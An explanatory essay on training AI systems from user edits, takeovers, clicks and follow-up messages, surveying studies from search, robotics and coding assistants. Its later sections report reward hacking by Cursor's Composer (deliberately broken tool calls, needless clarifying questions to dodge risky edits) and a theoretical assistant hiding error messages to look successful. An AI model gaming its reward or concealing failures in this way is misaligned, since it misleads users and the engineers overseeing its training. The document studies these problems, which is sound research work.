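The best evidence from real users comes from programming. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people use the tool each day. When the tool makes a suggestion, Echo records the code just before and just after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes either block. It then takes the code now between the two blocks as the right answer, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, edited it or typed something completely different.

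The programmer may have written far more code than a single suggestion would contain, so a language model trims it to the part that was needed at that moment. Further checks remove broken code and passwords. Echo then fine-tunes the completion model to produce the code that remains. It uses only the imitation signal, although a developer could also pair the final code with the rejected suggestion.

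Over five months, as the team improved this process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and from 25.0% to 37.6% for users outside the company. In some of the training data, the right answer was to make no suggestion, and withholding suggestions can by itself raise the acceptance rate. But the share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, whereas that share fell when JetBrains filtered out weak suggestions. Echo's users therefore seem to have received better suggestions as well as fewer bad ones. The five-month figures follow one product over time, so other changes to the product or its users may have contributed.

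Dong and colleagues argue that final code is reliable because programmers are responsible for making it work. They admit that the code may still be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround, and that a model trained on it could learn the workaround.

### When an edit is a poor lesson

The salesperson in the example may have learned about Friday from a colleague. If the request did not mention the date, a model that imitates the edited sentence learns to state dates it cannot know. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in medical notes. It studied 30,000 patient visits in which an AI tool had drafted the note, and estimates that clinicians added information unsupported by the model's input to over 45% of the notes they edited. The additions may still have been correct, since the clinicians may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

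Because no public data on real edits exist, Jeong and colleagues tested the effect on training by having a language model revise AI-drafted hospital summaries to match the ones clinicians had written for the same patients. Three small models trained on the revised summaries included more of what the clinicians had recorded, but also made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

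The remedy was to split each revision into separate changes and undo those that the patient's earlier notes did not support. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary to be better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

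Many small edits are a matter of taste. If one clinician prefers bullet points and another prefers full sentences, a model trained on both clinicians' edits may learn an average. Jeong and colleagues also tried to remove such edits, but even experts found them hard to identify. Three experts agreed unanimously on only 16 of 25 edits, and the automatic labels matched the experts' majority view on 13. Removing supposedly personal edits also made two of the models' summaries less similar to the clinicians' on some measures, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone. Taste is a problem mainly for a model that serves many people, since a tool that adapts to one user, as CIPHER does, should learn that user's taste.

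A user may also send a draft unchanged without reading it. Imitation and the cost objective would still reward that draft. In the preference objective, the two terms cancel when y and y′ are identical, so the draft has no effect on training. A developer who suspects that users are not reading drafts can use preference pairs, but then loses the information from unchanged drafts that users read and liked.

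People who edit a draft tend to stay close to it, so the edit distance may understate how far the draft was from what they would have written alone. This causes the same problem for imitation as partial editing does, but it can be an advantage for preference learning, since the two texts differ only where the user saw a reason to change something.

### Corrections in situations the machine got itself into

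A supervisor watches a robot or self-driving car and takes over the controls when necessary, because the machine cannot submit its next movement as a draft for someone to revise. The log records what the machine did before the override and what the person did afterwards. The main argument for training on such records comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

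Suppose a program learns to drive by imitating an expert's laps, and in situations like those in the laps it makes a mistake at each step with probability ε. One mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, and the program may then get every remaining step wrong. A drive of T steps has T chances for that first mistake, which can lead to as many as T mistakes in total, so the number of extra mistakes can grow as T²ε. If T is 100 and ε is 0.1%, that is 10 extra mistakes, and doubling the length of the drive quadruples the number.

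Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples. After learning from an initial set of demonstrations, the program drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The program then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If the program now chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations it reaches, it makes at most uTε extra mistakes on average, where u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert drives from then on. With the same numbers and u equal to 3, that is 0.3 extra mistakes, and doubling the length of the drive only doubles that figure. The advantage depends on the expert being able to recover from a wrong action. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the expert can steer back within a few steps, so u is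 small, but after a crash u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

In a kart-racing game, a program trained on an expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly identical and did not show how to recover. A program trained with DAgger never fell off the track after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario stuck against one. The program trained on them often got stuck there, while the one trained with DAgger learned to get out.

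Edits have the same advantage over a collection of well-written emails, because the salesperson corrects the mistakes the tool actually makes, including ones a good writer would never make and so never show how to fix.

### Learning from the decision to take over

DAgger needs the expert to label every situation while the program drives. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person take over when they see fit and imitates what they do, which works well only if the person performs the task well. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes RLIF, a method that assumes only that people take over when something has gone wrong. RLIF gives a negative reward to the situation just before the takeover, so the robot learns to avoid whatever prompted the person to step in, even if the person's own movements were clumsy.

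Teegavarapu and colleagues tested these assumptions by recording eight people as they supervised simulated robot arms. The robot's action just before a takeover was typically about as good as its actions at other times. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, so penalizing the last action before a takeover may punish one that was no worse than the others. People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the one the robot was learning, such as gripping an object from the other side.

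Q-OIL therefore gives a small bonus reward for the person's actions during a takeover, which encourages the robot to try similar movements without requiring it to copy them. The robot could then learn to get into trouble so that someone would rescue it. To prevent that, Q-OIL keeps two estimates of future reward. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other counts only success at the task, and Q-OIL uses it to value everything that happens after each step, so the bonus does not raise the estimated value of the steps before a takeover. As people intervene less, the bonus has less influence.

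With four people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL outperformed all the other methods, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. Teegavarapu and colleagues then trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while a robot that combined imitation of the corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% and 30%, but each robot made only ten attempts.

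The study also suggests that a comparison of training methods can favour the wrong one if it uses simulated users who behave unrealistically. When the researchers simulated people who intervene after a lack of progress, six training methods ranked in the same order as with real people. An older simulation, in which people react to single bad actions, matched the real ranking less well.

Other recent work tries to learn from people without copying their mistakes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) proposes copying people in situations where they are reliable and otherwise using the robot's own estimates of future reward. *GAINS* (2026) estimates the range of outcomes an action might have and chooses actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. On two real tasks, its robots finished faster than the people who had demonstrated them, which imitation alone would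 be unlikely to achieve.

These robots can surpass their teachers because they also receive a reward for completing the task. In the 2025 paper, a robot gains 10 points for success and loses 0.05 for every other step. If a person's correction does not help, the robot can learn that from the result. An email tool usually has no comparable measure of success, so if the salesperson replaces a good sentence with a worse one, the log contains no evidence of the mistake.

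Overrides also take a lot of human time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL, which several of these studies use for comparison, because someone has to keep intervening throughout training. Newer methods need less intervention. On five tasks with a real robot arm, *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher average success rate.

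## The case for learning from passive usage data

Collecting passive usage data takes none of the user's time. The data build up with every session and include people who would never press a feedback button. They also show what people did, which may differ from what they would say if asked.

Ratings can be extremely scarce. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (Shou, Bo and colleagues, 2020) studied the boxed answers that a commercial search engine shows above its ordinary results. Each box had links for rating the answer, and people used them less than once for every 100,000 answers shown. Negative ratings outnumbered positive ones by about 17 to 1, so a developer who wanted equal numbers of positive and negative examples would have had to discard most of the ratings.

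Paying people to label examples is slow too, especially for code. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024), by the programming-assistant company Augment Code, estimates that a person might need a whole day to understand enough of a million-line program to label a single suggestion. Public code is a poor substitute because people seldom publish half-written programs, which are what a code-completion tool has to work with. Augment Code instead recorded how programmers changed their code as they worked, and used the records to train a reward model. It reports that this improved results on its own benchmark as much as doubling the size of the completion model would have.

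### How search engines learned from clicks

A search engine could treat every click as a vote for that result. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested that idea by tracking students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result might have been better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students. These students' clicks reflected relevance, but also trust in the ranking. When independent judges considered the second result on the screen more relevant, the students still clicked only the first in 10 searches and only the second in 7. When the judges preferred the first, the students clicked only the first in 15 searches and only the second in 1.

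Clicks also depend on the rest of the page. When the researchers reversed the list for another group of students, those students clicked less relevant results on average, presumably because they chose the best of what they saw.

Joachims and colleagues therefore used clicks only to compare results with one another. People mostly read a list from the top, so someone who clicks the third result has probably seen and skipped the first two. The click suggests that the third result is better than those two, even if none of them is good. Trust in the ranking cannot explain this preference, because the person chose a lower-ranked result over higher-ranked ones.

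Suppose someone searches a library's website for "special collections" and clicks the third result. They then go back, search for "rare books", and click the second result.

| Position | "special collections" | "rare books" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | F |
| 2 | B | G (clicked) |
| 3 | C (clicked) | H |
| 4 | D | I |
| 5 | E | J |

The first search suggests that C is better than A and B for "special collections", and the second that G is better than F for "rare books". *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) added rules for using the two searches together. If the person wanted the same thing both times, they would probably have liked to see G the first time, so G should rank above A, B, D and F for "special collections". D is included because people usually look at one result below the last one they click. E is left out because the person probably never saw it.

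These extra preferences can teach the search engine to find a page that does not contain the words in the query. One person who typed "NDLF" into Cornell University's library search got only meeting notes, probably because the page they wanted, the National Digital Library Foundation's site, did not contain the abbreviation.

Judges who read the pages agreed 78.2% of the time with the rule that a clicked result is better than a skipped result above it, compared with 50% for guessing. For preferences between a page clicked in the second search and pages from the first, judges agreed 68.0% of the time if the person had clicked something in the first list. If the person had clicked nothing there, they agreed 84.5% of the time, almost as often as two judges agreed with each other (86.4%).

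To train on these preferences, Radlinski and Joachims gave each page d a score for each query q:

score(d, q) = w · Φ(d, q)

Φ is a list of features, including the page's original position and the words in the query, and w is the list of weights that training adjusts. The preference for G over A becomes

score(G, q) ≥ score(A, q) + 1 − ξ

where ξ, which cannot be negative, allows for preferences that turn out to be wrong. Training looks for small weights that also keep the total of these allowances low. Almost every preference favours a lower result over a higher one, so a program could satisfy most of them by turning the original ranking upside down. Radlinski and Joachims prevented this by requiring the original ranking to keep a minimum positive weight.

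Researchers tested a method for learning rankings from searches and clicks on the Cornell library's search engine, where 9,949 searches and 7,429 clicks yielded 120,134 preferences. Visitors then saw a list that mixed results from the old and new rankings. In about 1,200 searches, they clicked more of the new ranking's results 32% of the time and more of the old one's 20% of the time, with no difference in the rest.

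Abundant data can make up for much random error. In Radlinski and Joachims (2005), *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, simulated searchers misjudged results, so that between 5% and 48% of the preferences were wrong. The ranking improved at every level of error, though by less as errors became more common. However, more data will not remove a consistent bias, such as searchers' trust in the top result, so the search engine still needs a rule that corrects for it.

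### When no click is good news

The right rule also depends on the product. In an example from Shou and colleagues, someone who asks for a child's normal body temperature and reads the correct figure in the answer box has no reason to click. Someone who asks about adults but gets the same passage about children may click through to the source to look for the right figure, so here the click is a sign of failure. For more than two thirds of the relevant passages, nobody clicked the source, although the search engine had shown each passage about 50 times. A chat assistant has the same problem, since a satisfied user may read the answer and leave.

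Shou and colleagues combined 14 measures of behaviour, including time on the results page and clicks on other results. The answer was usually relevant if people stayed on the page for a while and clicked nothing, and usually poor if they ignored its source and clicked other results. A model trained on these measures agreed with human judges 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the click rate alone.

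They then used that model to label 4 million pairs of questions and passages, trained an answer-selection model on those labels, and finished its training with human labels. With 5,000 human labels, the answer-selection model scored a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 76.5% of the time. A model trained only on 30,000 human labels did so 75.3% of the time. Behavioural data had therefore replaced about five sixths of the human labelling, but the researchers still needed people to establish what the behaviour meant. The benefit of adding inferred labels levelled off at around 4 million examples, perhaps because of errors in those labels.

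### Behaviour as a measure of confidence

Recommender systems must interpret people's inaction on a much larger scale, because nobody watches or buys more than a tiny share of what is available. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender built for a digital television service that could not ask its viewers for ratings. The paper argues that how much someone watches a programme is a poor measure of how much they like it. They may watch a favourite film once and a fairly good series every week, or leave the television on while they sleep. But repeated viewing is less likely to be accidental, so it does increase confidence that they like the programme.

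Let r be the number of times a viewer has watched a programme, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing. Hu and colleagues turned r into two numbers. The preference p is 1 if the viewer watched any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

c = 1 + αr

With α set to 40, which worked well in the experiments, the weight c is 1 for a programme the viewer never watched, 29 for one they watched 70% of, and 81 for one they watched twice. Not watching gets little weight because the viewer may never have heard of the programme.

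The model represents each viewer by a list of numbers x and each programme by a list y, and predicts the preference as x · y. Training minimises the sum, over every viewer and programme, of

c (p − x · y)²

plus a penalty on large values of x and y, which discourages the model from fitting accidents in the data. A wrong prediction about a programme that someone watched twice therefore costs 81 times as much as an equally wrong prediction about one they never watched.

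Some television recorders had logged hundreds of viewings of one programme, so Hu and colleagues made confidence grow with the logarithm of r. They also discounted programmes that came on after the viewer had stopped changing channels, so that the third programme in a row counted half as much and the fifth counted for almost nothing.

The researchers trained several models on four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes. Each model ranked all the programmes for each viewer, and the researchers then checked the positions of the programmes that viewer watched for the first time the following week. A lower average position is better, and a random order would give 50%.

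| How the model used viewing records | Average position in the list |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first, for everyone | 16.5% |
| Amount watched treated as liking | 13.4% |
| Watched or not, all with equal confidence | 10.5% |
| Watched or not, weighted by confidence | 8.6% |

This test measures how well a model predicts viewing, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender should find programmes people would otherwise miss. Still, *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes the method as a competitive benchmark 17 years later. A developer could apply the same idea to accepted code, giving more weight to a line that has survived a month than to one that has survived a minute.

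### Learning from the user's next message

A click can help rank existing pages, but a language model has to learn what to write. Users often say what was wrong with an answer in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses these messages to train the model, without a separate program to classify them or score the answers.

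In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for one word. Training then takes four steps:

1. The training program takes the conversation up to the question (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. It adds o to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
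3. It runs the same model on the longer prompt and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer it gave.
4. It compares these probabilities with the original ones, and adjusts the model to make each token more or less likely accordingly.

For the i-th token, the comparison is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) ÷ π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ]

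If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.1, A_i is about +0.2 for "YES" and −1.8 for the comma. The program then applies the same policy gradient as Cursor Tab, with A_i in place of the reward. This method mostly penalises the unnecessary words, whereas a rejection would have penalised the whole answer.

The method depends on the model's ability to understand the complaint. It also needs to ignore messages unrelated to the answer, and it mostly did in the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely changed. Occasionally the method treated a change of subject as mild approval.

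The main experiment used 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of roughly 3% of the large public collection WildChat, favouring conversations in which users complained, corrected the model or asked for a revision. It yielded about 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. Older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had written the answers, so the data were not on-policy and the updates were only approximate. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, before and after training. The last column shows a second run on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat.

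| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every score slightly. Random conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the maths and coding score. Although passive data may be plentiful, most of the benefit here came from the small share of conversations in which users had said something useful about the answer.

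A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on general requests (from 37.9 to 46.1) but got worse at maths and coding (from 9.0 to 7.8). When the researchers trained it to imitate the logged answers instead, its score on general requests fell to 18.9. The logged answers were poor examples, so the improvement came from the users' replies.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After a model was trained on 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judging model preferred its answers to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that malicious users might exploit this to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interaction, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish their messages from honest feedback.

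### Training Composer on live use

Developers usually train coding agents such as Cursor's Composer on simulated programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues argued that these simulations reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the agent, and that a model built to imitate the person would introduce its own errors.

Cursor therefore also trains Composer on live sessions, in cycles of about five hours. Each update draws on billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Because the rewards are still very noisy, Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress, and a company with far fewer users might struggle to copy the method.

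Cursor tested the results by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give neither the underlying rates nor the number of users, so it is hard to judge how large or certain these improvements are. The shorter delay might also have put some users in a better mood, regardless of the code's quality.

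Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first was to deliberately make a broken tool call (a command to read a file or run a program) when it was likely to fail at a task. This worked because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call has no effect on the total. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

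In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking more questions a worse choice than editing. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor's engineers, who were monitoring it, changed the reward.

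Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want to finish their work and are less forgiving. Each attempt at cheating becomes "a bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

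The example of the clarifying questions only partly supports this argument. Needless questions presumably annoyed users, yet the reward kept encouraging such questions until the engineers noticed a change in a separate measure. Users can expose cheating only if their annoyance shows up in something the company records and someone then works out the cause.

### Users who leave no trace

Many users do nothing that a developer can interpret. Of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, about 6,000 ended after a single answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave them out because they had no follow-up message. Some of those users had probably got what they needed, and others had probably given up. Recording more user activity does not necessarily help, since Augment Code found that logs of every keystroke, mouse movement and window change contain too much noise.

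Reactions may also become rarer. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and get feedback only every few hours. They think each reaction would then be more informative, because the person would be judging finished work.

### Permission to use the data

Someone who deletes a line of code may not know that the deletion could train a model. Whether they have agreed to this depends on the product's terms and on how easily they can refuse.

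Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), individual Copilot users who do not opt out give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on their prompts, the surrounding code and Copilot's suggestions. Users still own this material, and GitHub promises not to share it with outside model providers for their own training. Opting out only stops further collection, but users can separately ask GitHub to delete their data. In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on its "legitimate interest" in developing AI, a legal basis that does not require consent but gives users a right to object.

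GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may train on snippets that Copilot processes while someone is working in one. That person may not own the code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* therefore bars staff from using personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval.

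GitHub describes its opt-out approach as established industry practice and reports that training on data from Microsoft's employees had already raised acceptance rates in several languages. Augment Code took a stricter approach in 2024, using only its own developers' data and contributions from people who had opted in. Asking people to opt in gives clearer permission but probably draws on a less typical group. An opt-out system collects far more data, some of it from people who never noticed the setting.

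Even GitHub's system excludes business customers and, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*, students and teachers with free Pro plans. Apart from Microsoft's and GitHub's own staff, the data therefore come mostly from people with individual plans. If teams in other companies work differently, collecting more data from the same people will not teach the model how those teams work.

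## The case for distrusting both signals

The case against both signals starts from Kongsilp's point that people's reactions cannot contain information they did not have. A salesperson who doesn't know that a shoe is out of stock will send the drafted email offering it without changing the sentence, and will use the tool again the next day. The log then shows an acceptance, an unchanged draft and a return visit, all of which look like success. Collecting data from more salespeople who also don't know would only add more acceptances.

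### Feedback on what people can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this idea into mathematics. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training raises a reward inferred from their choices. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the person, and o the part the person saw. After seeing o, the person gives each possible course of events s′ a probability B(s′ | o). If the same events always look the same, training learns, up to a constant,

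G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

This is how good the events look to the person, which may differ from G(s).

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and a user who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. A failure with a visible error scores −1. If the assistant hides the error, the same failure scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6. They prove that whenever the model that looks best is not the best, it makes its results look better than they are, or gives up some real value to make a good impression (for instance, by filling the log with needless detail), or both.

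A developer could try to correct for this by working out what users believe, but that does not always help, because the developer can infer only the average value users place on the possible outcomes behind a clean log. Suppose users think a clean log means an 80% chance that the installation worked, and the average is 0.6. That fits values of 1 for a working installation and −1 for a failed one, but it also fits 0.5 and 1, which would make failure the better result. Reactions to visible failures would show which pair is right here, but in other cases no feedback can. The problem disappears if people know exactly how the model behaves and reason perfectly, since they would then discount a clean log by the right amount.

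### What small models learned from thanks

Kongsilp repeatedly trained small language models in 127 runs, each simulating up to a year. The model attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and each night the program fine-tuned a small add-on to the model on these "lessons". Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. The score, from 0 to 100, is how well the model's purchases matched the requests, averaged over 50 requests kept out of training. Untrained models scored about 13.

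The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all:

| Judge | What it went by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
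| None | No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work learned quickly and then lost most of what they had learned. In the year-long runs, the self-judging models that also received user feedback peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes was still at 61. The stated verdict never marked a failure as a success, but it provided at most seven lessons per run.

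Kongsilp then built a separate model to score users' reactions without access to the attempt or its result. Its second version scored reactions from simulated shoppers, who sometimes gave up politely. One asked for men's loafers, got nothing, thanked the shopping model warmly for trying and left. The scoring model gave that reaction the top score with 92% confidence. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night. The shopping models in those runs mostly stopped buying anything, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day and never recovered.

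These shoppers knew they had got nothing, so the error was in how their reactions were interpreted. A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version, but its labelling guide included a reply almost identical to the loafers one, so this was not an independent test. Four of its five runs stood at 53 to 60 on day 14. But clear approval was rare, so they got only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp could not establish.

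Across 97 WebShop runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons generally scored lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. It also comes mostly from differences between judges, and it shrinks to −0.61 without the runs judged by true outcome. The first night gives better evidence, because every model started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that used a reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. The other thirteen all ended at 28 or above, except one in which the model never received a lesson.

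### Customers who could not see the result

In the next test, the models worked as customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks success in a database the customer never sees, so customers couldn't check whether the agent had succeeded. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The reader correctly took this for sincere approval. Of the conversations it accepted as lessons, 80% were failures that customers had thanked the agent for.

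That figure is close to what random choice would have produced. Before training, the larger model in these runs passed 25% of airline tasks and 11% of retail tasks, so most conversations were failures. Overall, customers' thanks gave almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded, though this varied by domain. In conversations recorded before training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after only 6% of successful airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. Some airline requests broke the rules and the agent was right to refuse them, which may be why airline customers seemed happier when the agent failed.

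After 30 days, training on thanks had lowered the larger model's overall success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The contrast was clearer on airline tasks, where the models trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on thanks averaged 2%. The smaller model accepted few lessons, and its success rate fell less.

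These models were small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may be better judges of their own work. On WebShop, they learned little beyond completing a purchase, and a few bad training examples could undo that habit. All the users were also simulated, and simulated users tend to be too polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in an earlier version of the benchmark. These people were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for customers played by GPT-4o. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite phrases in 19.9% of people's messages and 39.2% of simulated ones. Real customers would probably thank a failing agent less often than Kongsilp's simulated customers did.

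Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, asked three people to rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench without telling them the outcomes. The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, of which 23 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate in the whole sample was almost the same (57.3%), so their satisfaction did not predict success. However, they were reading transcripts of someone else's problem. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between users' satisfaction with voice assistants and the share of task steps completed. Satisfaction may be fairly good for ranking whole systems but a poor label for a single conversation.

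Letting people see more does help them catch failures. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users judged 56% of failed tasks done when the agent delivered its work, but only 27% after a check of the website's actual state.

### Rules that assume someone is checking

Governments often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that people cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. They create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm to the human overseer. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green told the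 Financial Times that one practical reason people cannot do this checking is that they have tight schedules and many cases. Green would instead make institutions responsible by requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. A developer who treats every decision a reviewer left alone as correct shares the policies' assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors.

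The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then accepted more than half of those underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

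Workers were less consistent when the displayed score was too high, and many of the errors were small. Still, people in a real job overrode a faulty machine, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and open the underlying records, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. The workers had information that the score lacked, so the case counts against Green's argument but fits the principle that people can react only to what they can see. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists this "epistemic access" as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to change the result, self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that organisations have to design oversight deliberately and test whether it works.

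Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as taking responsibility, slowing a process down, or treating the people affected with dignity. Crootof and her colleagues propose regulating the person and the machine as one system, as the law already does for railways and nuclear reactors. These other roles are a good reason to keep a reviewer, but an approval from someone whose role is to take responsibility is weak evidence that the machine was right.

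The principle also matters less for questions of taste and value. In a discussion of Bridgers, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, both sides agreed that people are by definition the source of information about human values. For example, no information in a hidden database could show that a salesperson is wrong to find a draft too stiff.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do next, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. These actions are passive usage data, and they can reveal failures that the user could not see at first, though only after a delay.

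### What could replace users' reactions

Verified outcomes are the obvious alternative, and they worked best on WebShop. They are available only where someone can write a test for success, which is possible for a refund but hard for a letter of condolence. Tests can be wrong too. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those it passed. Some participants may have been mistaken, but the benchmark accepts only the expected final state of the database, even when a request has several reasonable solutions. A test can also miss what the user cared about. In a case from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), an assistant's program passed and its worked answer was correct, but the assistant wrongly explained the step the user wanted to understand.

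Correct lessons can also be unbalanced. When Kongsilp trained the customer-service models on true outcomes, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, which were already the easiest for the models. The larger model's success rate on telecom tasks, which it was not trained on, fell from 32% to 10%.

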